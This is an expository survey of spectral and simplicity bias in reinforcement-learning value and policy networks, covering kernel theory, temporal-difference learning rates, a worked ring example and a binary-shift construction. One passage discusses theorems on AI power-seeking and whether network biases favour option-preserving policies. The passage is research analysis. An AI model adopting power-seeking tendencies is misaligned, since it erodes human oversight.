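# Spectral and simplicity bias in the value and policy networks of reinforcement learning

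## What it means for a value or policy network to prefer simple functions

Spectral bias is the tendency of a neural network to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gradient descent trains it by adjusting them in small steps that reduce its error. A large network can fit almost any target if it trains for long enough, but training usually stops sooner, so what the network has learned by then depends on which parts of the target it fits first. In reinforcement learning, where value networks estimate future reward and policy networks choose actions, that order can affect which behaviour a reward produces.

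### Agents, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making decisions in sequence. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. The reward function determines the reward for each state, or for each state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal of training is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

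The value function $V(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from state $s$ under a given policy. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the same sum when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards. An agent that has the Q-function of the best policy can act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in each state.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a column of five cells in which the episode ends at either end. From the three cells between, the agent can move up or down, and the only reward is 1 for entering the bottom cell. If the discount factor γ is 0, future rewards are ignored, and only the move into the bottom cell has any value. If γ is 1, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer down to up, since it can turn round and collect the same reward later. With γ at 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the lowest of the three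 cells, 0.9 from the middle and 0.81 from the highest. Moving up from the middle is worth 0.9 × 0.81, about 0.73, so moving down is better. Although only entering the bottom cell is rewarded, the value of moving down decreases gradually with distance from it. A value network has to fit the value function, which can differ greatly in shape from the reward function.

### What the networks do

Backgammon has roughly $10^{20}$ states, too many to list in a table of values. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) uses this figure to explain why a neural network replaced the table. A value network, or critic, takes a state (or a state and an action) and outputs an estimate of its value. A policy network, or actor, takes a state and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. Some algorithms train only a critic and choose the action it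 rates highest. Policy-gradient methods adjust the actor directly to make actions with high Q-values more likely, and actor-critic methods train both networks.

Nobody can hand the critic its right answers, because the future rewards have not arrived yet. Temporal-difference (TD) learning puts the network's own estimate in their place. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, a common version (Q-learning) sets the target for $Q(s,a)$ at

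$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and moves the estimate part of the way toward it. Suppose every estimate in Murphy's column starts at zero. The first step into the bottom cell gives the cell above it a target of 1. Only once that estimate has risen does a step down from the middle cell have a target above zero, and the highest cell has to wait for the middle one. News of the reward travels backwards, one transition at a time, through estimates that are still wrong.

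When an agent stores its value estimates in a table, it can change each one without affecting the others. A network uses the same parameters for all states, so a training step on one state also changes the estimates for others. A kernel records this effect for each pair of inputs. The effect lets an agent estimate the values of states it has never visited. It also biases the network toward some functions over others, since a network that moves its estimates for similar inputs together has trouble fitting very different values for those inputs.

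### Slow waves first

The frequency $k$ of the curve $\sin(2\pi k z)$ is the number of complete waves it makes as $z$ goes from 0 to 1. At $k=1$ the curve changes slowly, while at $k=50$ two points only 0.01 apart can have opposite values. Fourier analysis expresses a function as a sum of such waves, each with its own amplitude. The low frequencies give the function its broad shape, and the high frequencies add sharp edges and fine detail.

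*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term spectral bias and tested the idea on sums of this kind. The researchers added ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, ..., 50, sampled the sum at 200 evenly spaced points, and trained a six-layer network with 256 units per layer to reproduce it. They trained for 80,000 steps and measured every 100 steps how much of each wave the network had learned. In one version all ten waves had the same amplitude, and in the other the amplitude rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1. The network fitted the slow waves first in both versions. The second version is more informative because the fast waves made up most of the error, so a network that reduced the largest error first would have started with them. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), another group observed the same order at the same time and named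 it the F-Principle.

Rahaman and colleagues also randomly perturbed the parameters of trained networks and found that the high frequencies broke down first. Fine detail seems to need many precisely tuned parameters, and only a small fraction of all possible parameter settings produce it. In a test on images of handwritten digits, they added a wave to the labels as noise. Low-frequency noise hurt the network's performance on new images, while high-frequency noise did little harm to the best score reached during training, because the network learned the digits before it fit the noise.

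In another experiment, they placed the inputs along a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower with up to 20 petals, and trained the network to fit the same signal along the curve each time. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the high frequencies. The flower's curve swings in and out, so a function that varies fairly slowly over the plane can produce a signal that varies quickly along the curve. How hard a target is to learn therefore depends on how the inputs are arranged in the network's input space, which for a reinforcement learning agent is the space of its observations.

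Engineers can change this order with Fourier features, which feed the network sines and cosines of its input. These features have become standard in some fields, according to *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026). *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that policy networks given plain coordinates responded weakly to rapid variation in their input, and that Fourier features strengthened the response even before any training on the task. So common designs have spectral bias by default, but its strength depends on the design.

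A bias in the order of fitting matters mainly when training stops early. On a small constructed problem, Yang and colleagues found that a four-layer value network fitted the correct value function badly after 400 passes through the data and well after 2,000. A network three times as deep did no better than the four-layer network when both were stopped at 400. Many reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between gathering experience and training on it, which limits how many training steps the network gets before the agent acts on its estimates.

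### Simplicity bias and how to measure it

Simplicity bias is the general tendency of networks to settle on simple functions, for some stated measure of simplicity. Spectral bias is narrower. It measures simplicity by frequency and concerns the order of fitting, with low frequencies learned before high ones. Simplicity bias can also concern the function a network computes at the start or end of training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) attributes the bias to the map from parameters to functions. It argues that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so randomly chosen parameters tend to give a simple function even without gradient descent.

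*SimBa* (2024), a study of network design for deep reinforcement learning, and *Neural Redshift* (2024) both measure a function's complexity as its average frequency, weighted by how strongly each frequency is present. A function with equal parts of frequency 2 and frequency 10 has a complexity of 6. *Neural Redshift* also uses two other measures. One uses polynomials instead of waves, so a straight line counts as very simple. The other is how far a computer can compress a record of the function's values.

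Another measure of simplicity is the number of linear pieces in the function. Most networks in this literature consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases, so along any line through the input space it is a chain of straight segments. Rahaman and colleagues show that the number of pieces times the steepest slope limits how strong the high frequencies can be. The size of the parameters limits the slope, and the parameters grow only gradually during training. They give this as part of the reason networks learn high frequencies late.

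Description length is the most general of these measures: the number of bits that the shortest description of a function takes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use it to predict which of several solutions a network will choose. If $L(p)$ is the length of a model $p$ in bits, and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost, then with $N$ examples an ideal compressor picks the model with the smallest

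$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

With few examples, the first term dominates, which favours a crude, short model. As $N$ grows, the gain in accuracy from a longer model outweighs its extra length. In a test on images of digits, colour matched the right answer often but unreliably, while shape determined it. The theory predicts that a network will rely on colour when data are scarce and on shape when they are plentiful, and the networks did so. On this account, how simple a function a network prefers depends on the amount of data.

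These measures can disagree. A sine wave of frequency 50 has a very short description, but its frequency is high and approximating it takes many straight segments. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews evidence that different measures are closely correlated for Boolean functions (functions that map strings of zeros and ones to a zero or a one), but its authors knew of no such comparison for the popular image datasets. A finding about Fourier content is some evidence about description length, but probably not strong evidence when the function repeats a pattern.

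### Two senses of "smooth"

In a maze where the agent observes only its coordinates, two squares can give the network almost the same input but have very different values. For example, square A is next to the goal, and square B is right behind A on the other side of a wall, so that walking from B to A takes 20 steps. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.9, the value of A is 1 and the value of B is $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12. The value function changes sharply across the wall, but an agent that walks from B to A never encounters that change, because each step on the way changes the value by at most 0.1.

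This value function is smooth along transitions, meaning that it changes little between a state and the states that follow it. It is not smooth in the observations, because it can change sharply between similar network inputs. A function can also be smooth in the observations but not along transitions. If the maze has a portal from its left edge to its right edge, the horizontal coordinate is still a smooth function of the observations, but it jumps by the full width of the maze when the agent steps through.

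Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, put the transition sense into a formula. For a policy π they add up, over all states, the gap between a state's value and the expected value of the next state:

$$\rho(V) = \sum_x \left| V(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[V(x')] \right|.$$

A small total means a smooth function. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) uses a slightly different quantity, the graph total variation, which squares the difference between each pair of connected states before averaging. A state of value 0.5 that is equally likely to lead to states of value 0 and 1 adds nothing to the first total, because its value equals the average of theirs, but it does add to the graph total variation.

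The wall problem also appears in experiments. In *The Laplacian in RL* (2018), agents in grid mazes received extra reward for being close to the goal. One version measured closeness in raw coordinates, another in a representation learned from which states lead to which. In a single open room, every version of the extra reward beat the plain reward. In two mazes with walls, combining the plain reward with the learned distance did clearly better than all the other options. *Reinforcement Learning with Options and State Representation* (2024) makes the same point with four connected rooms, where one neighbour of a state can be closer on the map even though another takes fewer steps to reach.

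Researchers who report that an agent "learns smooth functions first" may mean smooth in the observations or smooth along transitions, and either claim can be true without the other. Lyle and colleagues argue that TD learning and the network have opposite biases. Tabular TD learning first corrects the parts of the value function that are rough along transitions, whereas most networks favour functions that are smooth in the observations.

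### Which rewards, and which policies

One question about the bias toward simple functions is which reward functions training can realize, meaning that training on them produces a near-optimal policy. A reward function may be easy to write down but still require a value function that the network cannot fit in the available training time.

Chandrasekar and Machado show what can go wrong when slow components are all there is. They approximate a reward $r$ by the $k$ patterns that vary most slowly along transitions, and prove that the error this causes in the optimal value function is at most

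$$\frac{\|r\|_G}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\lambda_{k+1}}},$$

where $\|r\|_G$ is the graph total variation of the reward and $\lambda_{k+1}$ measures the roughness of the first pattern left out. Smooth rewards need few patterns and jagged ones need many. A far-sighted agent has less margin, since at γ = 0.99 the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is already 100. In a four-room maze with five patterns, the best policy for the approximated reward never reached the goal. Their cut-off is absolute, though, and a network under spectral bias is only slow to fit the rough parts.

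A poor fit to the value function does not always spoil the policy either. In *Representation Policy Iteration*, Mahadevan (2012) used a chain of 50 states with rewards at states 10 and 41. Five slow patterns approximated the value function only roughly but still produced a nearly optimal policy, and 20 produced the exact policy. The agent only needs to assign the better action a higher value, so an error matters when it reverses that ranking. Whether a network realizes a reward function therefore depends on both the size of its errors and how close the competing actions are in value.

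Another question is whether the bias favours option-preserving policies, which keep many later outcomes reachable, over option-neglecting ones, which give them up early. This matters because some theorems about power-seeking in AI treat all reassignments of a reward alike. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give the example of Pac-Man, who can die at once to a ghost or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and survival is best in four of them. Their theorems extend this kind of count to training processes that are retargetable, which roughly means that permuting the reward can move the result from one set of outcomes to another. A biased network may follow some of the reassignments and fail on the rest. Turner and Tadepalli cite DQN, an early deep reinforcement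 learning algorithm, which never leaves the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge under any of the item-based rewards they consider. They attribute this to poor exploration, but a network that cannot fit the required value function in time could invalidate the count in the same way. The definition of simplicity bias does not determine which kind of policy benefits, because staying alive may take a simpler function than dying early in one environment and a more complex one in another.

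## Theory of what gradient descent and temporal-difference learning fit first

When training stops early, most of a value network's remaining error is in the patterns it fits slowly. For very wide networks, theorists can calculate these patterns. A network that learns from fixed targets fits low-frequency patterns first, while a table of values that learns from its own estimates fits patterns in nearly the reverse order. Both effects act on a value network trained with TD learning, and how they combine depends on the environment.

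### Why some errors shrink faster than others

Suppose a network has to match the targets $y_1,\dots,y_n$ at the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Write $f(x_i)$ for its output and $e_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ for its error, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. The gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ lists how strongly the output at $x_i$ responds to each parameter. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

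$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\sum_j e_j\,\nabla f(x_j).$$

If the step is small, the output at $x_i$ changes by the dot product of $\nabla f(x_i)$ and $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta f(x_i)=-\eta\sum_j K_{ij}\,e_j,\qquad K_{ij}=\nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j).$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is large when the outputs at inputs $i$ and $j$ depend on the same parameters in the same way. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this kernel in 2018 and named it the neural tangent kernel.

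The targets stay put, so the errors change by as much as the outputs do, and one step turns the list of errors $e$ into $(I-\eta K)e$. An eigenvector $u$ of $K$ is a pattern of errors that $K$ merely rescales, so that $Ku=\kappa u$ for some number $\kappa$, its eigenvalue. Since $K$ is symmetric, we can choose eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and every list of errors is a sum of them. The part of the error along $u$ therefore evolves on its own. Each step multiplies it by $1-\eta\kappa$, and after $t$ steps the factor is

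$$(1-\eta\kappa)^t\approx e^{-\eta\kappa t}.$$

Shrinking that part to a fraction $\delta$ of its original size takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/(\eta\kappa)$ steps, so halving the eigenvalue doubles the number of steps.

Two inputs that the network treats as similar might have $K_{11}=K_{22}=1$ and $K_{12}=0.9$. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, correcting one also helps correct the other, and the eigenvalue is 1.9. If one output is too low and the other is too high by the same amount, the corrections nearly cancel, and the eigenvalue is 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, reducing the error to 5% of its initial value takes about 15 steps in the first case and about 300 in the second.

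All this assumes that the kernel $K$ stays the same during training. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, explain that as the layers grow wider, each parameter has to move less to fit the data, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel does not change at all. Theorists call this regime lazy training. The guarantees for finite networks require very many units. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, start from a theorem that requires the number of units to grow as the seventh power of the number of training examples, which would mean more than $10^{21}$ units for the 1,001 examples in their experiments. They used 16,000 or fewer and still found close agreement with the formula.

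### Polynomial or exponential?

Relating training time to frequency requires the eigenvectors of the kernel, which are easiest to find when the inputs lie evenly around a circle. The kernel then depends only on the angle between two inputs, so its eigenvectors are sines and cosines. Basri and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network whose units have a bias, an adjustable constant added to each unit's input. At high frequency $k$ the eigenvalue approaches $1/(\pi^2k^2)$. The number of steps needed to fit a wave is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so it grows as $k^2$, and a wave of twice the frequency takes four times as many steps.

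To test this, they trained networks on one frequency $k$ at a time until the error fell to 5% of its original value. The number of passes through the data grew as $k^{1.94}$ for both the two-layer network and a network with five hidden layers, and as $k^{2.11}$ for a ten-layer network with skip connections. In a separate demonstration, a network trained on the sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14 fitted the slower wave after 50 passes and the whole function after about 22,000. Under the $k^2$ law, the faster wave should take only about 12 times as many passes as the slower one, so the full fit was probably a much stricter standard than a 5% error.

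A low frequency does not guarantee fast learning. If the units have no bias terms, the eigenvalue is exactly zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards, and the two-layer network cannot represent $\cos 3\theta$. When Basri and colleagues trained only the second layer of such a network on 51 points from that curve, it passed through all of them using even frequencies but fit the curve badly between them.

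With more input coordinates, the analogues of sine waves are spherical harmonics, polynomials on a sphere whose degree $k$ corresponds to frequency. Bietti and Mairal prove that for a two-layer ReLU network with $p$ input coordinates, the non-zero eigenvalues fall as $k^{-p}$ at high degree, so the number of steps grows as $k^p$. On an ordinary sphere ($p=3$), Basri and colleagues measured exponents of 2.87 for a two-layer network with bias and 3.13 for a deep one. Depth does not seem to change the law much. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that with bias the eigenvalues fall no faster than $k^{-p}$ at any number of layers. Geifman, Galun and colleagues also found polynomial decay for convolutional networks in *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (2022). Training only the last layer does change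 the law, and Bietti and Mairal show that the eigenvalues then fall by a further factor of $k^2$.

Reinforcement learning researchers often make a stronger claim. Yang and colleagues, for example, write in their abstract that high frequencies need "exponentially more gradient update steps" than low ones. That is wrong for a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs, where the dependence on frequency is not exponential, and they cite a polynomial bound in the body of the paper. The number of steps can grow exponentially, but in other variables.

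What a network fits depends most obviously on the number of training steps. Yang and colleagues derive that, after a fixed number of steps, the error left along each eigenvector shrinks exponentially as its eigenvalue increases. When training is short, even a modest polynomial gap in learning speed can therefore leave high frequencies almost unlearned. For example, if the eigenvalue at frequency $k$ is $1/k^2$ and training stops when 5% of the error at frequency 1 remains, 47% remains at frequency 2 and 97% at frequency 10.

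The input dimension matters too. For inputs on a $d$-dimensional sphere, with $d$ much larger than the degree $k$, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, derive a lower bound on the eigenvalue of order $d^{-(k-1)}$, which falls exponentially with the degree. If the bound is tight, going from degree 2 to degree 4 with $d=100$ multiplies the number of steps by 10,000, compared with about 4 on a circle. They argue that some such slowdown is unavoidable because a high-dimensional space has so many independent polynomials of each degree. This could be the relevant case for control tasks, since a robot's observation may hold dozens of joint angles and speeds. But the states a robot actually visits probably fill much less of the space than a uniform distribution on a sphere does.

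The last exception is the type of unit. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports that the gap between frequencies is polynomial for ReLU units but exponential for infinitely smooth ones, such as tanh. High frequencies can therefore take exponentially more steps to fit in a tanh network, but take only polynomially more in a ReLU network on low-dimensional observations.

Cao and colleagues also prove that a network can learn the patterns with large eigenvalues even when it is too narrow to fit all the data. In their tests, a two-layer network with 4,096 units learned a sum of harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4 from 1,000 examples. The lowest degree converged first even when the higher ones had larger amplitudes, as Rahaman and colleagues had found for sine waves.

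### Temporal-difference learning with a table

In TD learning the targets move, because they contain the agent's own estimates. To isolate what this does, Lyle and colleagues first replace the network with a table. Fix a policy, and let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities that it moves the agent from each state to each other state. The TD target for the whole table $V$ is $R+\gamma PV$, where $R$ lists the rewards. If every state gets equally many small updates, the table follows

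$$\frac{dV}{dt}=R+\gamma PV-V=-(I-\gamma P)(V-V^\pi).$$

The second form uses the fact that the true values $V^\pi$ satisfy $V^\pi=R+\gamma PV^\pi$. Now take an eigenvector $v_i$ of the transition matrix, with $Pv_i=\lambda_iv_i$. The part of the error along $v_i$ shrinks as

$$e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda_i)t}.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ indicates how rough $v_i$ is along transitions. Lyle and colleagues measure this roughness with a sum $\rho(V)$, called the expected variation, in which an eigenvector's term for state $x$ is $(1-\lambda_i)|v_i(x)|$. A function with eigenvalue 1, such as a constant, has no expected variation, while a function with eigenvalue $-1$ flips its sign at every step. The roughest patterns therefore have the largest rates, and tabular TD learning fits them first.

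A temporal-difference update can leave most of an error uncorrected when the target is computed from estimates that share the error. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and every value in the table is too low by 1. The target for each state includes the next state's discounted estimate, so it is too low by 0.99, and the target and the current estimate differ by only 0.01. If the errors instead alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ from one state to the next, the target's error has the opposite sign from the current estimate's, and the two differ by 1.99.

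Monte Carlo regression has no moving target, because it waits for the episode to end and uses the rewards actually received. Its expected target is $V^\pi$, so $dV/dt=V^\pi-V$ and every part of the error shrinks as $e^{-t}$. Any tendency of tabular temporal-difference learning to fit rough patterns first therefore comes from its moving target alone.

Lyle and colleagues put the same point as a bound on the TD error, the mismatch that the training loss measures. If $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_i^\pi$ are the amounts of $v_i$ in the estimate and in the true value function, then

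$$\|R+\gamma PV-V\|^2\le\sum_i(1-\gamma\lambda_i)^2(\alpha_i^\pi-\alpha_i)^2,$$

with equality when the eigenvectors are at right angles. (When they are not, the inequality needs an extra constant, since two nearly parallel eigenvectors can add up to more than the sum of their squares.) In the case above, an alternating error counts almost 40,000 times as much in the loss as a constant error of the same size. A low TD loss is thus weak evidence that the overall level of the values is right.

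### A ring of 20 states

Putting a network back in place of the table multiplies the update by the kernel:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=K(R+\gamma PV-V).$$

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) extends the fixed-kernel limit to TD learning on a fixed set of transitions, so the equation describes infinitely wide value networks in that setting. Learning now depends on the matrix $K(I-\gamma P)$, and Lyle and colleagues point out that its eigenvalues cannot in general be worked out from those of $K$ and $P$ separately. Some patterns can even grow, which makes training diverge. Yang and colleagues quote a condition that rules this out. With equally visited states and $\gamma=0.99$, it requires each state's kernel entries with all other states to add up to no more than 0.5% of its entry with itself. A kernel that meets this condition is close to a table, but the condition is sufficient rather than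 necessary, so training may still converge without it.

There are environments where the eigenvalues do simply multiply. Let 20 states form a ring, and let the policy step left or right with equal probability. The network observes the position on the ring, and its kernel depends only on the distance between two positions. Waves that fit a whole number of times around the ring are then eigenvectors of both matrices. The transition eigenvalue of the wave with $k$ cycles is $\lambda_k=\cos(2\pi k/20)$. For the kernel, assume eigenvalues of 1 for $k=0$ and $1/k^2$ otherwise, following the law for the circle. Regression on fixed targets then has rate $\kappa_k$, tabular TD learning has rate $1-\gamma\lambda_k$, and TD learning with the network has the product of the two. With $\gamma=0.99$:

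| Cycles $k$ | Transition eigenvalue | Regression, network | TD, table | TD, network | Reward-to-value factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.951 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.25 | 0.199 | 0.050 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.040 | 1.0 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.020 | 0.50 |

Between $k=1$ and $k=10$, the regression rate falls by a factor of 100 and the tabular TD rate rises by a factor of 34. Their product, which is the network's rate under TD learning, therefore falls by a factor of only 3. Under TD learning, the network needs about 51 units of time (learning rate times steps) to reduce the $k=1$ error to 5% of its initial value, and about 150 for $k=10$. Under regression, it needs 3 and 300 units.

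The two biases nearly cancel because the TD factor grows roughly as $k^2$, since $1-\cos x$ is close to $x^2/2$ when $x$ is small, while the kernel's eigenvalue falls as $1/k^2$. The cancellation would be incomplete with more inputs. On a sphere with $p$ coordinates, the kernel's eigenvalues fall as $k^{-p}$, but the TD factor for a walk in small steps still grows as $k^2$. For $p=3$, the product of the two falls as about $1/k$, which is a net bias toward smooth functions, and this bias gets stronger with each further coordinate.

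The constant pattern is an exception. The network could fit it immediately if the targets were right, but TD learning makes it the slowest of all, at 300 units of time. This may do little harm to the agent's choices. An agent that chooses between left and right by comparing the values of its two neighbours sees the same difference if all values are too low by the same amount. The second-slowest pattern, $k=10$, does not affect the comparison either, since it takes the same value on both neighbours.

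### The value function as a filter of the reward

The last column of the table follows from solving $V^\pi=R+\gamma PV^\pi$. If the reward contains an amount $r_k$ of the wave with $k$ cycles, the value function contains

$$\frac{r_k}{1-\gamma\lambda_k}$$

of it. The factor is about 17 for $k=1$ and 0.5 for $k=10$. A reward with equal parts of these two waves leads to a value function with 34 times as much of the slow one. The reason is that an agent wandering around the ring collects nearby rewards together, so rapid alternation averages out while broad differences accumulate.

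The claim that TD learning fits rough patterns first concerns the share of each pattern that training has fitted, and the rough patterns are a small part of the value function to begin with. In absolute terms, the filter and the TD rate cancel. Starting from zero, the network's estimate of pattern $k$ initially grows at rate $\kappa_kr_k$, in which $\lambda_k$ does not appear, because the target is just the reward while all estimates are zero. The network starts by fitting the reward function, slow waves first, and turns the result into a value function only as its own estimates feed back into the targets. Since the reward is rougher along transitions than the value function, the early estimates contain too much of the rough patterns. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the smooth patterns that the kernel could spread most usefully to new states reach the targets only late in training.

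The ring is also a favourable case, because positions that look alike are one or two steps apart. If the policy instead moves nine positions left or right at each step, and the observations stay the same, the transition eigenvalues become $\cos(2\pi\cdot9k/20)$. The wave with nine cycles then has the eigenvalue 0.951, which $k=1$ had before, so it is rough in the observations but smooth along transitions. The value function amplifies it by 17, and the network learns it at a rate of 0.058/81, or 0.0007. Reaching a 5% error takes over 4,000 units of time, compared with 51 for $k=1$ under the original policy. Both biases now slow the same pattern, which is one of the largest in the value function. This is also one way a value function can be rougher in the observations than its reward.

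The combined rates carry over to other environments with a different matrix. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Bordelon, Masset and colleagues, 2023) studies TD learning with fixed features, where the value estimate is a weighted sum of given functions of the state. The matrix is the average correlation of the features with each other at the same moment, minus $\gamma$ times their average correlation with the features one step later. Its eigenvalues set the speed of learning, and on the ring they equal the products in the table, apart from a common factor. In this theory, a reward function is easy if the weights of its value function lie mostly along eigenvectors with fast rates. For a walk on a two-dimensional grid, the paper compares a reward spread over many places with a sparse one. The value function of the spread-out reward had more of its weight in the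 fast directions, and its error fell faster, as predicted. This directly supports the idea that the shape of a reward affects how soon a critic can represent the value function, although only for a fixed policy.

Bordelon and colleagues also model the noise from sampling a limited number of trajectories at each step, which the smooth equations above leave out. In ordinary regression, this noise dies away as the fit improves, provided the features can express the target. In TD learning the noise persists, and the squared value error plateaus at a level proportional to $\eta\gamma^2/B$, where $B$ is the number of trajectories per step. They confirmed such plateaus with Fourier features on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A pattern that makes up a small part of the value function could stay below this error floor however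 long training runs. Lowering the learning rate over time removes the floor, but lowering it too quickly stalls learning before the slow patterns are learned.

### Frozen targets, learned features and changing policies

Many deep Q-learning algorithms compute their targets by taking the maximum over next actions of the Q-values from a frozen copy of the network, which they refresh only occasionally. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) extends the kernel theory to this case. Between refreshes, the maximum is a fixed number for each training example, so training is ordinary regression, and the error relative to the current targets shrinks fastest along the kernel eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The paper derives an exact formula for the Q-function at every moment of training,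 including when the training batches change.

For a fixed policy the ring shows what the freezing does. If the copy stays frozen for a time $T$, the error in pattern $k$ ends up multiplied by

$$\gamma\lambda_k+(1-\gamma\lambda_k)e^{-\kappa_kT}.$$

When $T$ is short, this reproduces the rates in the table. When $T$ is long enough for a complete fit, each refresh multiplies the error in pattern $k$ by $\gamma\lambda_k$, which is 0.99 for $k=0$, 0.94 for $k=1$, zero for $k=5$ and $-0.99$ for $k=10$. The error at the middle frequencies then disappears at once, while the error in the roughest pattern shrinks as slowly as the error in the constant one and flips sign at each refresh. The order in which TD learning fits a value function depends on the refresh schedule as well as on the network and the environment.

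The maximum is harder to analyze across refreshes because it is nonlinear, so patterns no longer evolve separately. The maximum of two slow waves, for example, has creases, which contain high frequencies. St-Arnaud and colleagues can compute the result step by step, but there is no longer a rate for each frequency. Their theory also assumes infinite width and a deterministic environment. They tested it on a small grid world with a key and a locked door, where the training loss jumped whenever new data came in and soon fell back to near zero. This suggests that the formula describes a working learner, but they did not measure which frequencies the learner fitted first.

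A fixed kernel also rules out feature learning, the adjustment of a network's inner layers to the task. Bietti and Mairal note that the lazy regime therefore cannot explain how the early layers of real image networks change to pick out useful features. In TD learning, such changes could strengthen either bias. Lyle and colleagues calculate the first correction for steps of finite size, which includes a penalty on the size of the parameter gradient and a term that discourages harmful interference between neighbouring states. They argue that rough early targets therefore push the network toward treating each state separately. This would make its kernel more like a table's, so the network would again fit rough components first. Their measurements of deep agents are consistent with this.

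Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, prove results for finite-width ReLU critics whose inner weights change during training. They construct a family of environments with episodes of $H$ stages. Each observation is a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and rewards and transitions both depend on unknown quadratic functions of that point. The critics take one gradient step per target refresh, and the targets include the maximum over actions. The first informative step already turns the hidden units toward the quadratic signal. Training all layers produces a response to that signal $2(d+1)$ times as large as training the last layer alone, which is consistent with Bietti and Mairal's finding that last-layer training has the stronger spectral bias. Critics for earlier stages also learn useful features from later-stage critics that are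 still inaccurate.

The prediction error in this setting falls exponentially once the number of updates exceeds the order of $Hd$, apart from sampling errors and shifts that are the same for all actions. These shifts are harmless for the same reason as the constant error on the ring. The theorem does not show which frequencies are learned first, because every signal in the family has degree 2. Cao and colleagues' fixed-kernel bound also gives a factor of $d$ at that degree, so there is no sign here that feature learning removes the slowdown from high dimension.

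Uneven visits to states are a less serious problem for the theory. In a table, if the agent visits a state a hundredth as often, it learns that state's value a hundred times more slowly, and Lyle and colleagues regard extending their tabular results to this case as straightforward. For networks, Cao and colleagues tried three uneven input distributions, including one that put three quarters of the inputs on one half of the sphere, and lower-degree components still converged first. States that supply targets but never receive updates are a more serious problem. Their values change only through the kernel, which Lyle and colleagues show can destabilize training.

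The largest gap in these theorems is that none describes how the fitting order changes as learning changes the policy. Bordelon and colleagues keep the policy fixed, and the agents of Li and colleagues act at random until learning is over. A practical agent acts on its estimates while they are still wrong. When its policy improves, $P$ changes, which alters which patterns are smooth along transitions, how much the value function amplifies each of them, and which states supply the data. A pattern that was slow to fit under the old policy may be fast to fit under the new one, or may no longer matter to the choice of action.

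## Constructed problems in which a simple reward has an intricate value function

On the ring of 20 states, the random walk averages out rapid changes in the reward, so the value function is smoother than the reward. Other dynamics have the opposite effect. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) constructs a problem with a single number as its state, two actions and a reward that is little more than one step up, but the optimal policy switches between the two actions at exponentially many points.

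### The binary-shift problem

The state $s$ is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. In binary, 0.1001 stands for 1/2 + 1/16, or 0.5625. Doubling the number and dropping the integer part deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place to the left, so 0.1001 becomes 0.001.

The problem's horizon $H$ sets the discount factor to $\gamma=1-1/H$, so rewards much more than $H$ steps away add little to the return. Action 0 shifts the digits of the state. Action 1 shifts them and then adds $2^{-H}$. The reward is 1 if the first digit of the current state is 1 and 0 otherwise, and action 1 subtracts $2(\gamma^{H-1}-\gamma^H)$ from it. For each action, the next state is a piecewise linear function of the current one with at most three pieces.

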